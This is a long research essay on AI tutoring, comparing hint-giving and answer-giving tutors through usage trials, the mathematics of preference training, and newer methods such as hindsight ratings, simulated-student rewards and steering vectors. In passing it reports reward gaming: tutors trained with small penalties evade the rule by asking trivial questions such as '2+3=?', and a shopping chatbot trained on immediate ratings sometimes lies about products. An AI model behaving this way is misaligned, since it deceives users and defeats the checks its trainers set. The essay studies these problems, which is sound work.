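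The human helpers added about one minute a week in the first district and 4.4 minutes in the second. Children with a helper read 71% to 80% more stories, though from a very low base. Their reading scores did not improve, and they were no more likely to log on at all.

The researchers don't know why so many children never started. Robinson, the lead researcher, suggested that some may have found the platform dull, or that teachers may have had them do something else, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*. Refusals to give answers can't be the reason, because these children never logged on. The platform gave children stories to read, and the researchers don't describe it as a tutor that withholds answers.

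### Sal Khan's account

In 2023, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan predicted that AI tutors would transform education. In April 2026, he told Chalkbeat that the organisation's chatbot, Khanmigo, had been "a non-event" for many students, who "just didn't use it much". The Miami Herald republished the interview as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Khan compared the chatbot to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which he said some will do but most won't. Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, said that students aren't good at asking questions and that a chatbot can only respond to what they ask.

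Khan Academy's figures fit this account. DiCerbo told K-12 Dive that the number of school students using Khanmigo rose from 40,000 in 2023–24 to 700,000 a year later. But Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students who have access engage with it. The growth probably reflects how many schools adopted Khanmigo more than how many students liked it. Khan Academy doesn't explain what counts as engaging, so the 15% can't be compared directly with the 96% in Tennessee, which counted anyone who sent at least one message in a school year.

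Khan later rejected the interpretation that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he blames a first version that students had to seek out, and says that Khanmigo worked as designed for those who engaged. As head of the organisation, he has an interest in blaming a problem that a redesign can fix. The new version opens automatically after a student makes a mistake. Khan also plans to give students credit for using it to redo problems they got wrong. If he does, use should rise, but it will be a poorer sign of whether students like the tutor.

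### Figures for study modes

Study modes could provide a more direct test, because the same person can switch between hints and answers at any time. No one seems to have published figures on how many people turn on a study mode or how long they leave it on.

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about coursework at the peak of the school year. Worldwide, people have up to 70 million conversations a week in which they test themselves, and 58% of these include the learner's own attempt. These figures don't separate study mode from ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI also acknowledges that its broader analysis of homework use can't yet show how often people are practising rather than just looking for a quick answer.

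OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams with ChatGPT's study mode or with ordinary web resources. Students offered study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. Some used it less than others during the 40-minute sessions, but OpenAI doesn't report by how much. Nobody in the trial had ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether students would have preferred it to study mode.

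### Whether refusals drive students away

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, attributes low use of Khanmigo in Tennessee to its refusal to give answers. According to the article, many students tried to get answers from it, got questions or hints instead, and largely stopped using it. Some evidence supports this explanation. A geometry teacher in Indiana told Chalkbeat that her students found Khanmigo frustrating, partly because it wouldn't give the answer and partly because it made mistakes. One Tennessee student responded to a question from Khanmigo by demanding the answer and saying there was no point in redoing a problem they had already got wrong.

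But Oreopoulos and Low did not test whether refusals made students leave, and their figures don't clearly show that students did. Students still in the sessions continued to average about 2.6 conversations a week from autumn 2025 to spring 2026. Their weekly practice meanwhile rose from 42 to 48 minutes, so they used Khanmigo slightly less per minute of practice. Many students could still have given up on Khanmigo without lowering the average number of conversations, if new students and a few heavy users made up for them.

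The low share of requests for answers doesn't rule out Barshay's explanation either. A student who has learned that Khanmigo won't give the answer has no reason to keep asking. The researchers could learn more by checking the message records to see whether students took longer to come back after a refusal than after other conversations.

Khan and the researchers emphasise low motivation as the explanation. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. Students in Tennessee did the practice that the sessions required, but much less of what was optional. This explanation overlaps with the tutors' refusal to give answers, because low motivation could reduce the use of hint-based tutors, which ask students to do more mathematics, and increase the use of tutors that finish the exercise for them.

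The effort of typing is probably a smaller part of the problem. Students could ask Khanmigo for help with a single click, and on most exercises they didn't. In late January 2026, Khan Academy also made the chat open by default, with no detectable change in how often students wrote. But after clicking, a student still has to answer the question Khanmigo asks, while a tutor that gives answers could require only a click or a pasted question.

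Some students may need an adult to prompt them to use a tutor. The best evidence comes from the reading trials, which assigned helpers at random, and there the helpers increased use only a little. The effect differed a good deal between sites, so what adults do probably matters more than whether they are present. Every Tennessee group had a teacher or specialist, but the trial didn't vary what they said about Khanmigo. Some schools don't want adults to send children to a chatbot. One district official told LA School Report that teachers there must provide any extra help themselves.

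The teacher may also have been a better source of help than the tutor. In a group of four to eight, a student who is stuck can ask the teacher, and Khan Academy has videos on each topic and marks the exercises. In the Turkish experiment, by contrast, the hint-based tutor was students' main way to check their answers, and they sent it more messages than other students sent the answer-giving tutor. Nobody recorded how often the Tennessee students asked a teacher or classmate instead. Some mistakes were probably slips that students could correct without help.

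The refusal to give answers therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason for low use in Tennessee, though it may well have put off students who came for answers. Many students don't use optional help even when it includes the answer. For example, half of the programming students never pressed "See Solution".

### The missing trial

No long trial seems to have randomly assigned students to an answer-giving or a hint-based tutor and recorded whether they kept using it. The Turkish experiment compared the two, but only over four supervised sessions. The Tennessee trial lasted two years but included only the hint-based tutor.

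A school district could supply the missing evidence by adding two groups to a trial like the one in Tennessee. One would have the same practice software without a chatbot, and the other would have a chatbot that gives the full solution on request. If refusals drive students away, use of the hint-based tutor should fall over the first weeks while use of the answer-giving one stays steady. If students don't seek optional help, they should neglect both. The group without a chatbot would show whether either tutor improved test scores. Greater use doesn't guarantee improvement, as the lower grades in the Maryland courses with an AI assistant suggest.

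The researchers would also need to find out what students use at home. The school's records would look the same whether a student who ignores its tutor works alone or gets answers from ChatGPT.

A study in Estonia is large enough to test whether students are less likely to keep using a tutor that withholds answers. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford are following nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months and plan to track persistence and motivation as well as test results. OpenAI has not said whether the study will randomly assign some students to a version that gives answers and others to one that withholds them.

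## How training on user preferences would treat the two tutors

Developers can act on user approval without waiting to see whether students keep using a tutor. In preference training, they adjust an assistant to produce more of the replies people prefer. If a modest majority prefers full answers, this training can lead the assistant to give answers almost every time, even to learners who would rather have a hint. Training can also favor hints, depending on who compares the replies, when they compare them and what they are asked to judge.

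### From comparisons to a changed assistant

Preference training usually starts with comparisons. A person sees the message "What is the answer?" and two replies, such as the full solution to the parallel-line problem and a question about slopes, and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, explains that these judgements take the place of a correct output, so nobody has to write the ideal reply.

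The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to people's choices:

P(answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_answer − r_hint)))

Here r_answer and r_hint are the scores of the two replies. The formula's result depends only on the difference between the scores, and it is 50% when they are equal. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

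Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the assistant could drift towards strange replies that happen to score well. Suppose the assistant has only these two replies to choose from, and gives the answer with probability q before training and p afterwards. The developer looks for the p that maximises

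p × r_answer + (1 − p) × r_hint − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first two terms are the average score. The part in square brackets measures how far the assistant has moved from its old habits, and β sets how much that movement costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r_answer − r_hint)/β)

Training multiplies the odds of giving the answer rather than a hint by exp(reward gap/β). Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. This method, called direct preference optimisation, is based on the same formula.

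Suppose people prefer an answer to a hint in 70% of comparisons. The reward gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the assistant starts out giving answers and hints equally often, a β of 0.5 multiplies the odds of answering by 5.4, and the assistant ends up answering 84% of the time. With a β of 0.1, it answers over 99.9% of the time. Only with a β of 1 would it answer 70% of the time, matching the users' preferences.

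The result also depends on how often the assistant gave answers before training. One that did so 90% of the time would do so 98% of the time after training with a β of 0.5. These figures show that, with a light penalty, training can make an assistant give answers almost every time even if only a majority of users prefer them. They aren't forecasts, because real assistants choose among countless possible replies and developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum.

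The calculation also assumes that people have compared answers with hints. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that comparisons can show a preference only about something that differs between the two replies. In the university AI course described earlier, an assistant with no teaching instructions gave hints or prompts in just over 2% of its replies. If a developer drew random pairs of replies from a similar assistant, only about 4% of the pairs would compare a hint with another kind of reply. Training would then mostly change how the assistant gives answers, and the score for hints would be based on very few examples.

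### When learners are the minority

General assistants serve many people who aren't trying to learn. Suppose 80% of users want a task done and prefer answers in 85% of comparisons, while the other 20% are learners who prefer answers in 40%. Together, they prefer answers in 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76% of comparisons. The table shows how training would change a model that starts with even odds of giving an answer or a hint, depending on whether the reward model can distinguish the two groups.

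| Whose comparisons set the scores | Answer preferred | Answers given after training, β = 0.5 | Answers given after training, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with a task | 85% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Learners | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| Everyone together | 76% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

With pooled scores and a β of 0.5, learners get answers 91% of the time, even though they prefer hints in most comparisons. In this example, learners would have to make up about 78% of users before the pooled scores favoured hints. The result is good for most users, so a developer looking at average approval might not notice a problem.

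A reward model scores a reply based on the conversation as well as the reply itself, so it can take some context into account. If a student writes "I have a test on Friday and want to understand this", the model can score a hint higher, provided the comparisons it was trained on included messages like that. But a student finishing a diagram for a physics report and a student revising slopes may both type only "What is the answer?", which gives the model no information about their different purposes.

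An assistant could ask which kind of help the person wants. One pupil who helped Lucas and colleagues design their Python tutor thought it was "a nice option" to be asked whether they wanted a hint or wanted to try alone. A system can also infer the person's goal during the conversation. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained one add-on to a language model for direct instruction and another for interactive guidance, then trained a router to choose between them after each student reply. Switching between them fitted simulated students' preferences better than using either add-on throughout, as judged by a language model.

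PRISM, a set of comparisons from 1,500 people in 75 countries, includes their demographic and social backgrounds, so researchers can study how preferences differ between people. But a person's background is a poor substitute for knowing what they want, because the same person may want an answer at work and a hint when revising.

Developers also often pool whole datasets, which can conflict. Movva and colleagues compared seven collections and found that jokes and informality made replies more popular on Reddit but less popular in PRISM. They warn that conflicting preferences, when mixed, may cancel out or affect the assistant in unexpected ways. For the same reason, a small set of classroom comparisons could lose its effect in a large mixture.

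### Comparisons of single replies

Few public datasets seem to compare hints and answers on homework problems. The nearest evidence in Movva and colleagues' analysis comes from HH-RLHF, an early and widely used collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. Raters chose replies that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question about 7 percentage points more often, after controlling for length. They chose replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question 14 points less often.

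Training can magnify a difference as small as 7 points. If direct advice won about 53.5% of otherwise similar comparisons, an assistant that initially gave direct advice half the time would give it about 80% of the time after training with a β of 0.1.

This evidence applies only loosely to tutors. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, including mathematics and programming. A clarifying question also differs from a hint, because it is meant to get missing information from the user, whereas a hint withholds an answer the tutor usually has.

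People may dislike it even more when a tutor withholds the answer. On LMArena, a website where visitors choose between chatbots' replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there. But many of those refusals were responses to toxic requests, so voters might be more patient with a tutor that says "Try the next step first."

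*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) offers a reason why raters might prefer a complete answer to a question. When they compare single replies, they can't yet see the question's benefit. The researchers therefore had simulated users answer the assistant's question, then judged the assistant's next reply. Assistants trained on these later judgements matched the answers users wanted 4% to 5% better than assistants trained on judgements of single replies.

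Even after one more message, a person judging the conversation might see only a student who is still stuck. A clarifying question helps as soon as the assistant gives a better answer, but the benefit of a hint appears when the student solves the problem, or perhaps on a test weeks later.

Tests suggest that reward models learn little about good tutoring from general preference data. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) used 482 examples in which an expert had improved a novice tutor's reply. The novices tended to correct mistakes by giving away the answer, while the experts used hints, questions and requests for the student to explain. Two reward models that did well on a general chat benchmark chose the expert's reply only slightly more often than chance.

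That result doesn't show that these models favoured answers, because they would then have scored the novices' replies higher more than half the time. The expert replies also differed in other ways, and the reward models are now old. A much smaller model that Macina and colleagues trained on teaching preferences scored the expert's reply higher 84% of the time. They built most of its training comparisons by rule, marking down replies that contained part of the solution, so its scores reflect what researchers consider good teaching, not what students like.

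### How the judge changes the winner

Teachers and students often want different things from the same tutor. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025), 189 educators played the part of students and talked to two AI models in turn. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o tied for first when these educators judged which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal. A pool of 206 educators and other experts who reviewed the same conversations ranked Gemini first and judged it the better tutor in 61% of its match-ups with ChatGPT-4o, excluding ties.

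One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it." The models differed in much more than how readily they gave answers, and Google was testing its own product. But differences between conversations can't explain why the teachers playing students and the experts preferred different models, because both groups judged the same conversations. Real students with deadlines might have disagreed with the experts more than those teachers did.

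The instructions given to judges can determine whether a reward model favours hints or answers. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) used language models to compare tutors' replies, with a prompt stating that a tutor should guide the student to the solution and not simply reveal it. A reward model trained on these choices would favour hints whether or not students liked them.

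Human judges who know about tutoring also tend to mark down replies that give the answer. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) had master's and doctoral students and professors compare replies from GPT-5 with replies from a small, much weaker model trained to tutor. The judges preferred the small model in 54.3% of about 35 comparisons, which is close to a tie. When they didn't choose GPT-5, the most common reasons were that it revealed the final answer or gave the student less help with reasoning.

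Developers can't avoid the problem by having an AI do the judging. When GPT-5 graded its own replies, it rated 76% of them as clearly giving the student something to do next. A small model trained to assess tutors gave that rating to only 20% of the same replies. Petukhova and colleagues found that many of the replies gave the full solution, which leaves a student little to do. But the small model sometimes gave high marks to vague questions unrelated to the student's mistake.

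### Judging a whole session

Learners can prefer questions to solutions when they compare both from start to finish. Adewumi, Simistira Liwicki and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of MEGA*, asked 34 master's students at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden to compare two ways of explaining mathematics problems. One gave a complete step-by-step solution. The other asked a question with two possible answers at each step, corrected wrong choices and gave the solution at the end.

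Two students judged each problem, and a preference counted only when both agreed. On 60 hard problems, both preferred the question-led tutor 47.5% of the time and the written solution 26.7% of the time (p = 0.02). On 60 easy problems, the figures were nearly equal, at 26.7% and 24.2%. Several students said that questions about simple arithmetic only slowed them down.

The comparison probably overstates the appeal of the questions. The students were told to read the solution before working through the same problem with the tutor, so they already knew where the questions were leading. They were also evaluating explanations for course credit, not trying to finish homework, and most said they usually preferred interactive learning. Even so, the result shows that people don't automatically choose the quicker explanation.

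In ratings of separate sessions, the Turkish students valued their hint-based tutor more than others valued the answer-giving one, while the Swiss robotics students found the Socratic tutor less efficient. Training on the Turkish ratings would therefore lead a tutor to give more hints, and training on the Swiss ratings would lead it to give fewer. However, the Turkish students may have valued their tutor because it had an answer key.

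The same people can favor different tutors depending on what they are asked. The university instructors studied by Chen and colleagues tended to prefer the chatbot that gave suggestions but to credit the Socratic chatbot with what they had learned.

The next table applies the penalty formula to several of these results, ignoring ties and disagreements. It assumes even starting odds and a β of 0.5. The programming survey comes from *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*.

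| Who judged, and what they judged | Share favouring the more direct help | Direct help given after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming students, on the help they prefer | 68% | 82% |
| Educators in the same survey | 38% | 27% |
| Instructors, on which chatbot they preferred | 62% | 72% |
| The same instructors, on which taught them more | 42% | 34% |
| Swedish students, after easy problems | 48% | 45% |
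| Swedish students, after hard problems | 36% | 24% |

Nobody collected these judgements to train an assistant, and "direct help" meant different things in each study. The samples are also small, and the survey asked about help in general, not about actual replies. But the judgements differ enough to matter. With the same penalty and starting point, the assistant could give direct help anywhere from 24% to 82% of the time, depending on which judgements it was trained on.

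Adding educators to the judges might not produce Socratic tutors. In the programming survey, Socratic questions were among the least popular forms of help with both students and educators. Training on either group's detailed preferences might favour examples or a step-by-step plan over a series of questions.

Records of behaviour are no more reliable. A developer who trained on the chess players' clicks would have given them more tips, even though many of them wanted to do without them. A developer who rewarded long conversations might instead train a tutor to ask too many questions. Chen and colleagues' instructors wrote more to the Socratic chatbot, but answering questions takes more writing whether or not the questions are good.

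### How current assistants handle requests for hints

If preference training has pushed assistants towards giving answers, they should be worse at holding back an answer than at explaining one, even when a student asks for a hint. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in all 20 assistants they tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

For each of 205 mathematics problems, a language model simulated six students with different personalities and preferences. Three wanted a hint before trying the next step, and three wanted to see the method demonstrated first. The assistants couldn't see the descriptions of the students and had to infer from the conversation what each one wanted. Another language model gave the assistant full, half or no credit for how well it had respected the student's request.

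On a scale from 0 to 100, the assistants averaged 86.6 for students who wanted a demonstration and 75.3 for students who wanted a hint, a gap of 11.3 points (95% interval 10.3 to 12.4). The gap was the same size on problems where all six conversations had ended in correct mathematics, so mathematical mistakes don't explain it.

In one example, GPT-6 Luna helped two students reach the same correct sum. The student who wanted a demonstration saw an example and then applied the method. The student who wanted a hint got the whole setup and only had to calculate the result. A check of the final answer would have rated both conversations equally successful.

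The result does not establish what causes this tendency. Preference training is one possible explanation, but assistants also learn from many written solutions, and developers often reward them for solving mathematics problems. This could lead them to usually give full solutions, whatever users prefer.

Hints are also harder to get right than demonstrations. The assistant has to work out which step the student wants to attempt and stop before it, and it can't take back a step it has revealed. A student who asked for a demonstration will usually be satisfied even if the assistant explains too much. So an assistant with no bias towards answers could still score lower on hints.

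The simulated students also differed in other ways. For example, one who wanted hints was frustrated, while one who wanted demonstrations was anxious. Deng and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of any single trait. Simulated students may also phrase their requests more clearly than real ones, who might just write "help".

A better test would compare the same model before and after preference training, with the same students and problems. If the gap grew, the training would be a likely cause. If the gap was already there, earlier training or the difficulty of giving hints would have to explain it.

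A score of 75.3 also means that the assistants respected much of what students asked for, so they could still give hints on request after their training. The conversations are weaker evidence of what the assistants do for students who don't ask, and that is where pooled preferences would matter most.

### Hints that please without teaching

Training could also keep the hints but make them less useful. In the study of adults learning to write equations, people were less frustrated when the Socratic tutor's questions led them to the right answer. If developers reward that satisfaction, the assistant may learn to ask questions that almost anyone can answer. One of the Swedish students noticed that the first of the two options was usually correct, so students could get through some problems without thinking.

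Such a tutor would count as hint-based and might get excellent ratings, but it would spare students much of the effort that retrieval practice depends on. Macina and colleagues give a related warning that a tutor could learn to earn high scores from their own reward model in ways that make its teaching worse.

Approval can therefore favour the better style of tutoring for reasons other than learning, and a developer could detect this only by testing students without the tutor. Rewarding an assistant for students' later test scores would address the problem more directly, but according to *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), even that reward favours teaching over giving answers only if the developer measures learning correctly.

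## Ways to train and deploy assistants that give hints to learners

Developers who don't want user approval alone to decide how an assistant teaches can reward it for what happens after the conversation, train it on judgements of good teaching, steer its replies without retraining it, or offer hints as a separate mode. Each method can produce an assistant that gives more hints. In two school trials, students seem to have learned more with such an assistant than with pre-written hints or ordinary lessons, but neither trial compared it with an assistant that gave answers.

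### Why approval is the cheaper signal

The obvious alternative to approval is test scores, but they are expensive to collect. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two tutors leaves students better able to work alone, and gives each tutor to the same number of students. The number of test scores the developer needs in each arm is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / gap)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Scores on the Turkish exam had an SD of 0.277. If the true gap between the two tutors is 0.028, the developer needs about 1,535 scores per arm. The main analysis estimated the gap at 0.050, which would require only about 480 per arm, but that estimate was uncertain, and a developer who relied on it could easily miss a smaller gap.

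The formula also does not account for the similarity of scores within a class. If differences between classes of 25 made up 10% of the variation in scores, the developer would need 3.4 times as many learners, or more than 5,200 per arm.

Detecting a user preference can take far less data than detecting a difference in exam scores. If users prefer answers to hints 70% of the time, about 47 comparisons are enough to distinguish this from an even split, with the same error rates. This is partly because the 70% preference is a much larger effect than the exam gap. With a gap of 0.028, a random student from the better group would outscore a random student from the other group only about 53% of the time, and detecting a 53% preference would take about 2,200 comparisons. Preferences are still quicker to collect, because a user can compare two replies in about a minute, while a test score requires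 a lesson and an exam.

Test scores are also less useful than user ratings for working out what to change. A student may exchange a dozen messages with a tutor and then get one score, which doesn't show which message helped. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on tutors built from language models, describes this as a problem for training. A thumbs-down on the question about slopes applies to a single reply. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for real test scores, several of which involve simulating the user.

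### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

People can judge advice better once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. In their simulated shop, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn the features of three products only by asking the chatbot.

In ordinary preference training, the rater judges the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. In the hindsight version, the rater waits until the customer has decided whether to buy and a language model has simulated the outcome, including whether the product meets the requirement. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

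Language models simulated the customers and raters during training. The researchers then tested both versions of the chatbot on 200 people. Each person shopped with one version, rated it, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
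| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

Developers could train a tutor by having a model simulate the student's attempt at the next parallel-line problem, then showing that attempt to the rater before the rater chooses between the full solution and the question about slopes. Liang and colleagues did not try this. Their closest setting was a chatbot that advised students on which courses to take.

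Teaching would be harder to simulate than shopping. A shopping simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but experiments on tutors are trying to find out whether a student who reads a solution can then solve the next problem. If developers built the simulator on the assumption that she can, answers would score higher than hints, and the opposite assumption would reverse the result. They would therefore have to fit the simulator to real test scores, though they might not have to repeat this for every new version of the tutor.

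The improvement might also be smaller for tutors. The shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings sometimes lied about the products, but a tutor that gives a correct solution isn't lying. At most, the student may misjudge how much she has learned from it.

### Rewarding a simulated student's success

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, replaced the human student altogether. They had a small open model tutor another model on mathematics problems, in conversations of up to 16 turns. After each conversation, the student model answered the problem several times, and other models judged whether the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful. The tutor then received

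reward = share of correct answers − λ × (1 if a judge rejected the conversation, 0 if all accepted it)

The penalty λ determines whether the tutor learns to give solutions or hints. Suppose the student always answers correctly after seeing the solution, but only half the time after hints. If λ is 0.25, the average reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for giving the solution and 0.5 for giving hints, so the tutor learns to give solutions. If λ is 0.75, the reward for giving the solution drops to 0.25, so the tutor learns to give hints.

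The table shows how the tutors did on 500 new problems. The second column is the increase in the share of problems the student model solved, compared with its attempts before the conversation.

| Tutor | Gain in problems solved | Conversations that gave away the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
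| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0 | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

A tutor trained with no penalty and rewarded for the student's success gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. The student model could still see the conversation when it answered, so it could copy the solution. The reward was therefore closer to a practice score than to a score on an unassisted test.

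The tutors learned to give hints because the reward penalized giving away solutions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues assumed that giving away solutions is bad teaching, so their results can't show whether it is. The penalty also didn't always work. In theory, when λ is above 1, a rejected conversation can never receive a higher reward than an accepted one, yet a tutor trained with λ = 1.25 still gave away 15.1% of solutions. Tutors trained with low penalties also got around the rule, for example by asking "2+3=?", which left the student almost nothing to do.

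With this method, the tutor stayed good at mathematics. One version lost less than two points on each of three general tests, while a model trained to imitate the approved conversations lost seven to nine points on two mathematics tests.

The researchers acknowledge that they used a single simulated student, gave no delayed test and did not try the tutor on real learners. A more basic problem is that the student model itself never changed. Anything it "learned" was in the text of the conversation and would be lost without that text. A simulation like this can't include a withdrawal design unless the developer adds a model of what students remember.

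### Training on judgements of teaching

Developers can instead ask people to judge how well a tutor teaches. Google's LearnLM Team did this in *LearnLM* (2024) without choosing one definition of good teaching, because schools and companies had told the team that the right behaviour depends on the subject, the age group and the product. Each training conversation began with an instruction about how to teach, such as not to reveal the answer. Raters judged how well the model's replies followed the instruction, and the team trained a reward model on those judgements.

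The same assistant can withhold answers in a school product and give them elsewhere. Instructions from a teacher or developer also take precedence over a student's later requests, such as "just tell me".

The experts who reviewed conversations liked LearnLM more than the experts who had played the learners did, as in Google's later comparison of Gemini and ChatGPT. Reviewers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini model it was built on. The experts playing learners clearly preferred it only to GPT-4o, and one found it "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student needed them. The team also says it is unclear how well high ratings from experts predict learning.

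*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial of LearnLM that Google and the mathematics platform Eedi then ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When students got a question wrong, 91 of them received a pre-written hint about their mistake, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each tutoring session, the platform randomly chose either a human or LearnLM under human supervision. LearnLM had instructions to ask guiding questions without revealing the answer.

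| Help after a mistake | Correct on retrying the question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the closest to an unassisted test, because students answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors could be due to chance (95% credible interval −1.4 to 12.4), but its lead of 10 points over pre-written hints is much more certain. All three kinds of help were meant to guide students to the answer, so the trial provides little evidence about how LearnLM would compare with a tutor that gives answers.

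The two columns also show why students' immediate results are a poor reward for training a tutor. Human tutors beat pre-written hints by 26 points when students retried the same question, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. Some drop is expected because the next topic is different, but a developer who rewarded the first result would greatly overestimate what tutoring achieves.

Supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with no more than a character or two changed. The most common reason for editing, behind 44.3% of edits, was to adjust the pace so that students didn't become exasperated. One tutor said LearnLM tried to "dig a little deeper" with children who already had the answer and wanted to move on. The students therefore had a more forgiving tutor than LearnLM would have been alone. Eedi has announced a larger test of supervised AI tutoring, a randomised trial in the United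 States in 2026.

### Steering a finished model

A developer can also change how a model teaches without retraining it. While a language model writes, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add another list, called a steering vector, at several points inside the model to make a particular kind of reply more likely.

The researchers made one vector for each of seven tutoring moves, which range from inviting the student to "go on", through hints, to stating the answer. To find the vectors, they had the model generate replies and a second model label the move in each. They then adjusted each vector until it made the right move more likely than the moves the model tended to confuse with it. The process took about five hours on specialised hardware.

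Thirty teachers tried the result in mathematics conversations with a simulated student, using sliders to control six of the moves. Of these teachers, 73.3% preferred the conversation they had steered over a neutral one from the same prompt. With so few teachers, the true share could be from about 56% to 86%. The comparison also favoured steering, because teachers could adjust the sliders and regenerate the conversation until they were satisfied.

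With sliders, a teacher could reduce direct explanation over a term, which fits the advice to show beginners more and withdraw help as they improve. But the method needs access to the model's internals, so a teacher can't use it on a commercial chatbot unless the company provides the controls. Fawzi and colleagues also had no real students, so their work doesn't show which setting helps students learn most.

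### Study modes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer hints as a mode within their general assistants. Anthropic came first, with Claude's Learning Mode in April 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT*. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* describes both Claude's and ChatGPT's modes as guiding students to the answer without doing the work for them.

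According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), study mode consists of instructions that the company wrote with teachers and other education specialists. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly in response to student feedback, even though this made the mode's behaviour less consistent. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. If OpenAI judges what works by what students like, this training would bring back the problem that study mode was supposed to solve.

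A student who asks ChatGPT's study mode for the answer gets a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). But users can turn the mode off at any point in the conversation. McKay notes in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* that Google's Guided Learning is just as easy to leave. It runs on LearnLM, and teachers can post links to it in Google Classroom, according to The Decoder's *Guided Learning in Gemini uses questions and explanations to deepen understanding*.

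Students may get more than hints even with a study mode on. A writing teacher tested ChatGPT's study mode for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). ChatGPT identified a deliberate mistake in scientific notation and explained how to fix it. With an essay, it first replied that it wouldn't write the paper, then suggested a thesis statement with blanks to fill in, and later rewrote the teacher's opening paragraph as an "example". This is one person's experience, but it suggests that withholding answers is harder in writing, where there is no single final answer.

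The largest trial of a study mode took place in Sierra Leone in late 2025. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, used the study mode, Guided Learning, in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked with it in pairs on questions their teacher had prepared, then discussed the material as a class. The other classes had ordinary lessons, though their teachers had received the same training.

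The Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher on a test that an outside company wrote and administered (95% CI 0.027 to 0.488). Only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave direct solutions. The higher score is the effect of the whole package, including the devices and the work in pairs, so it can't all be credited to hints.

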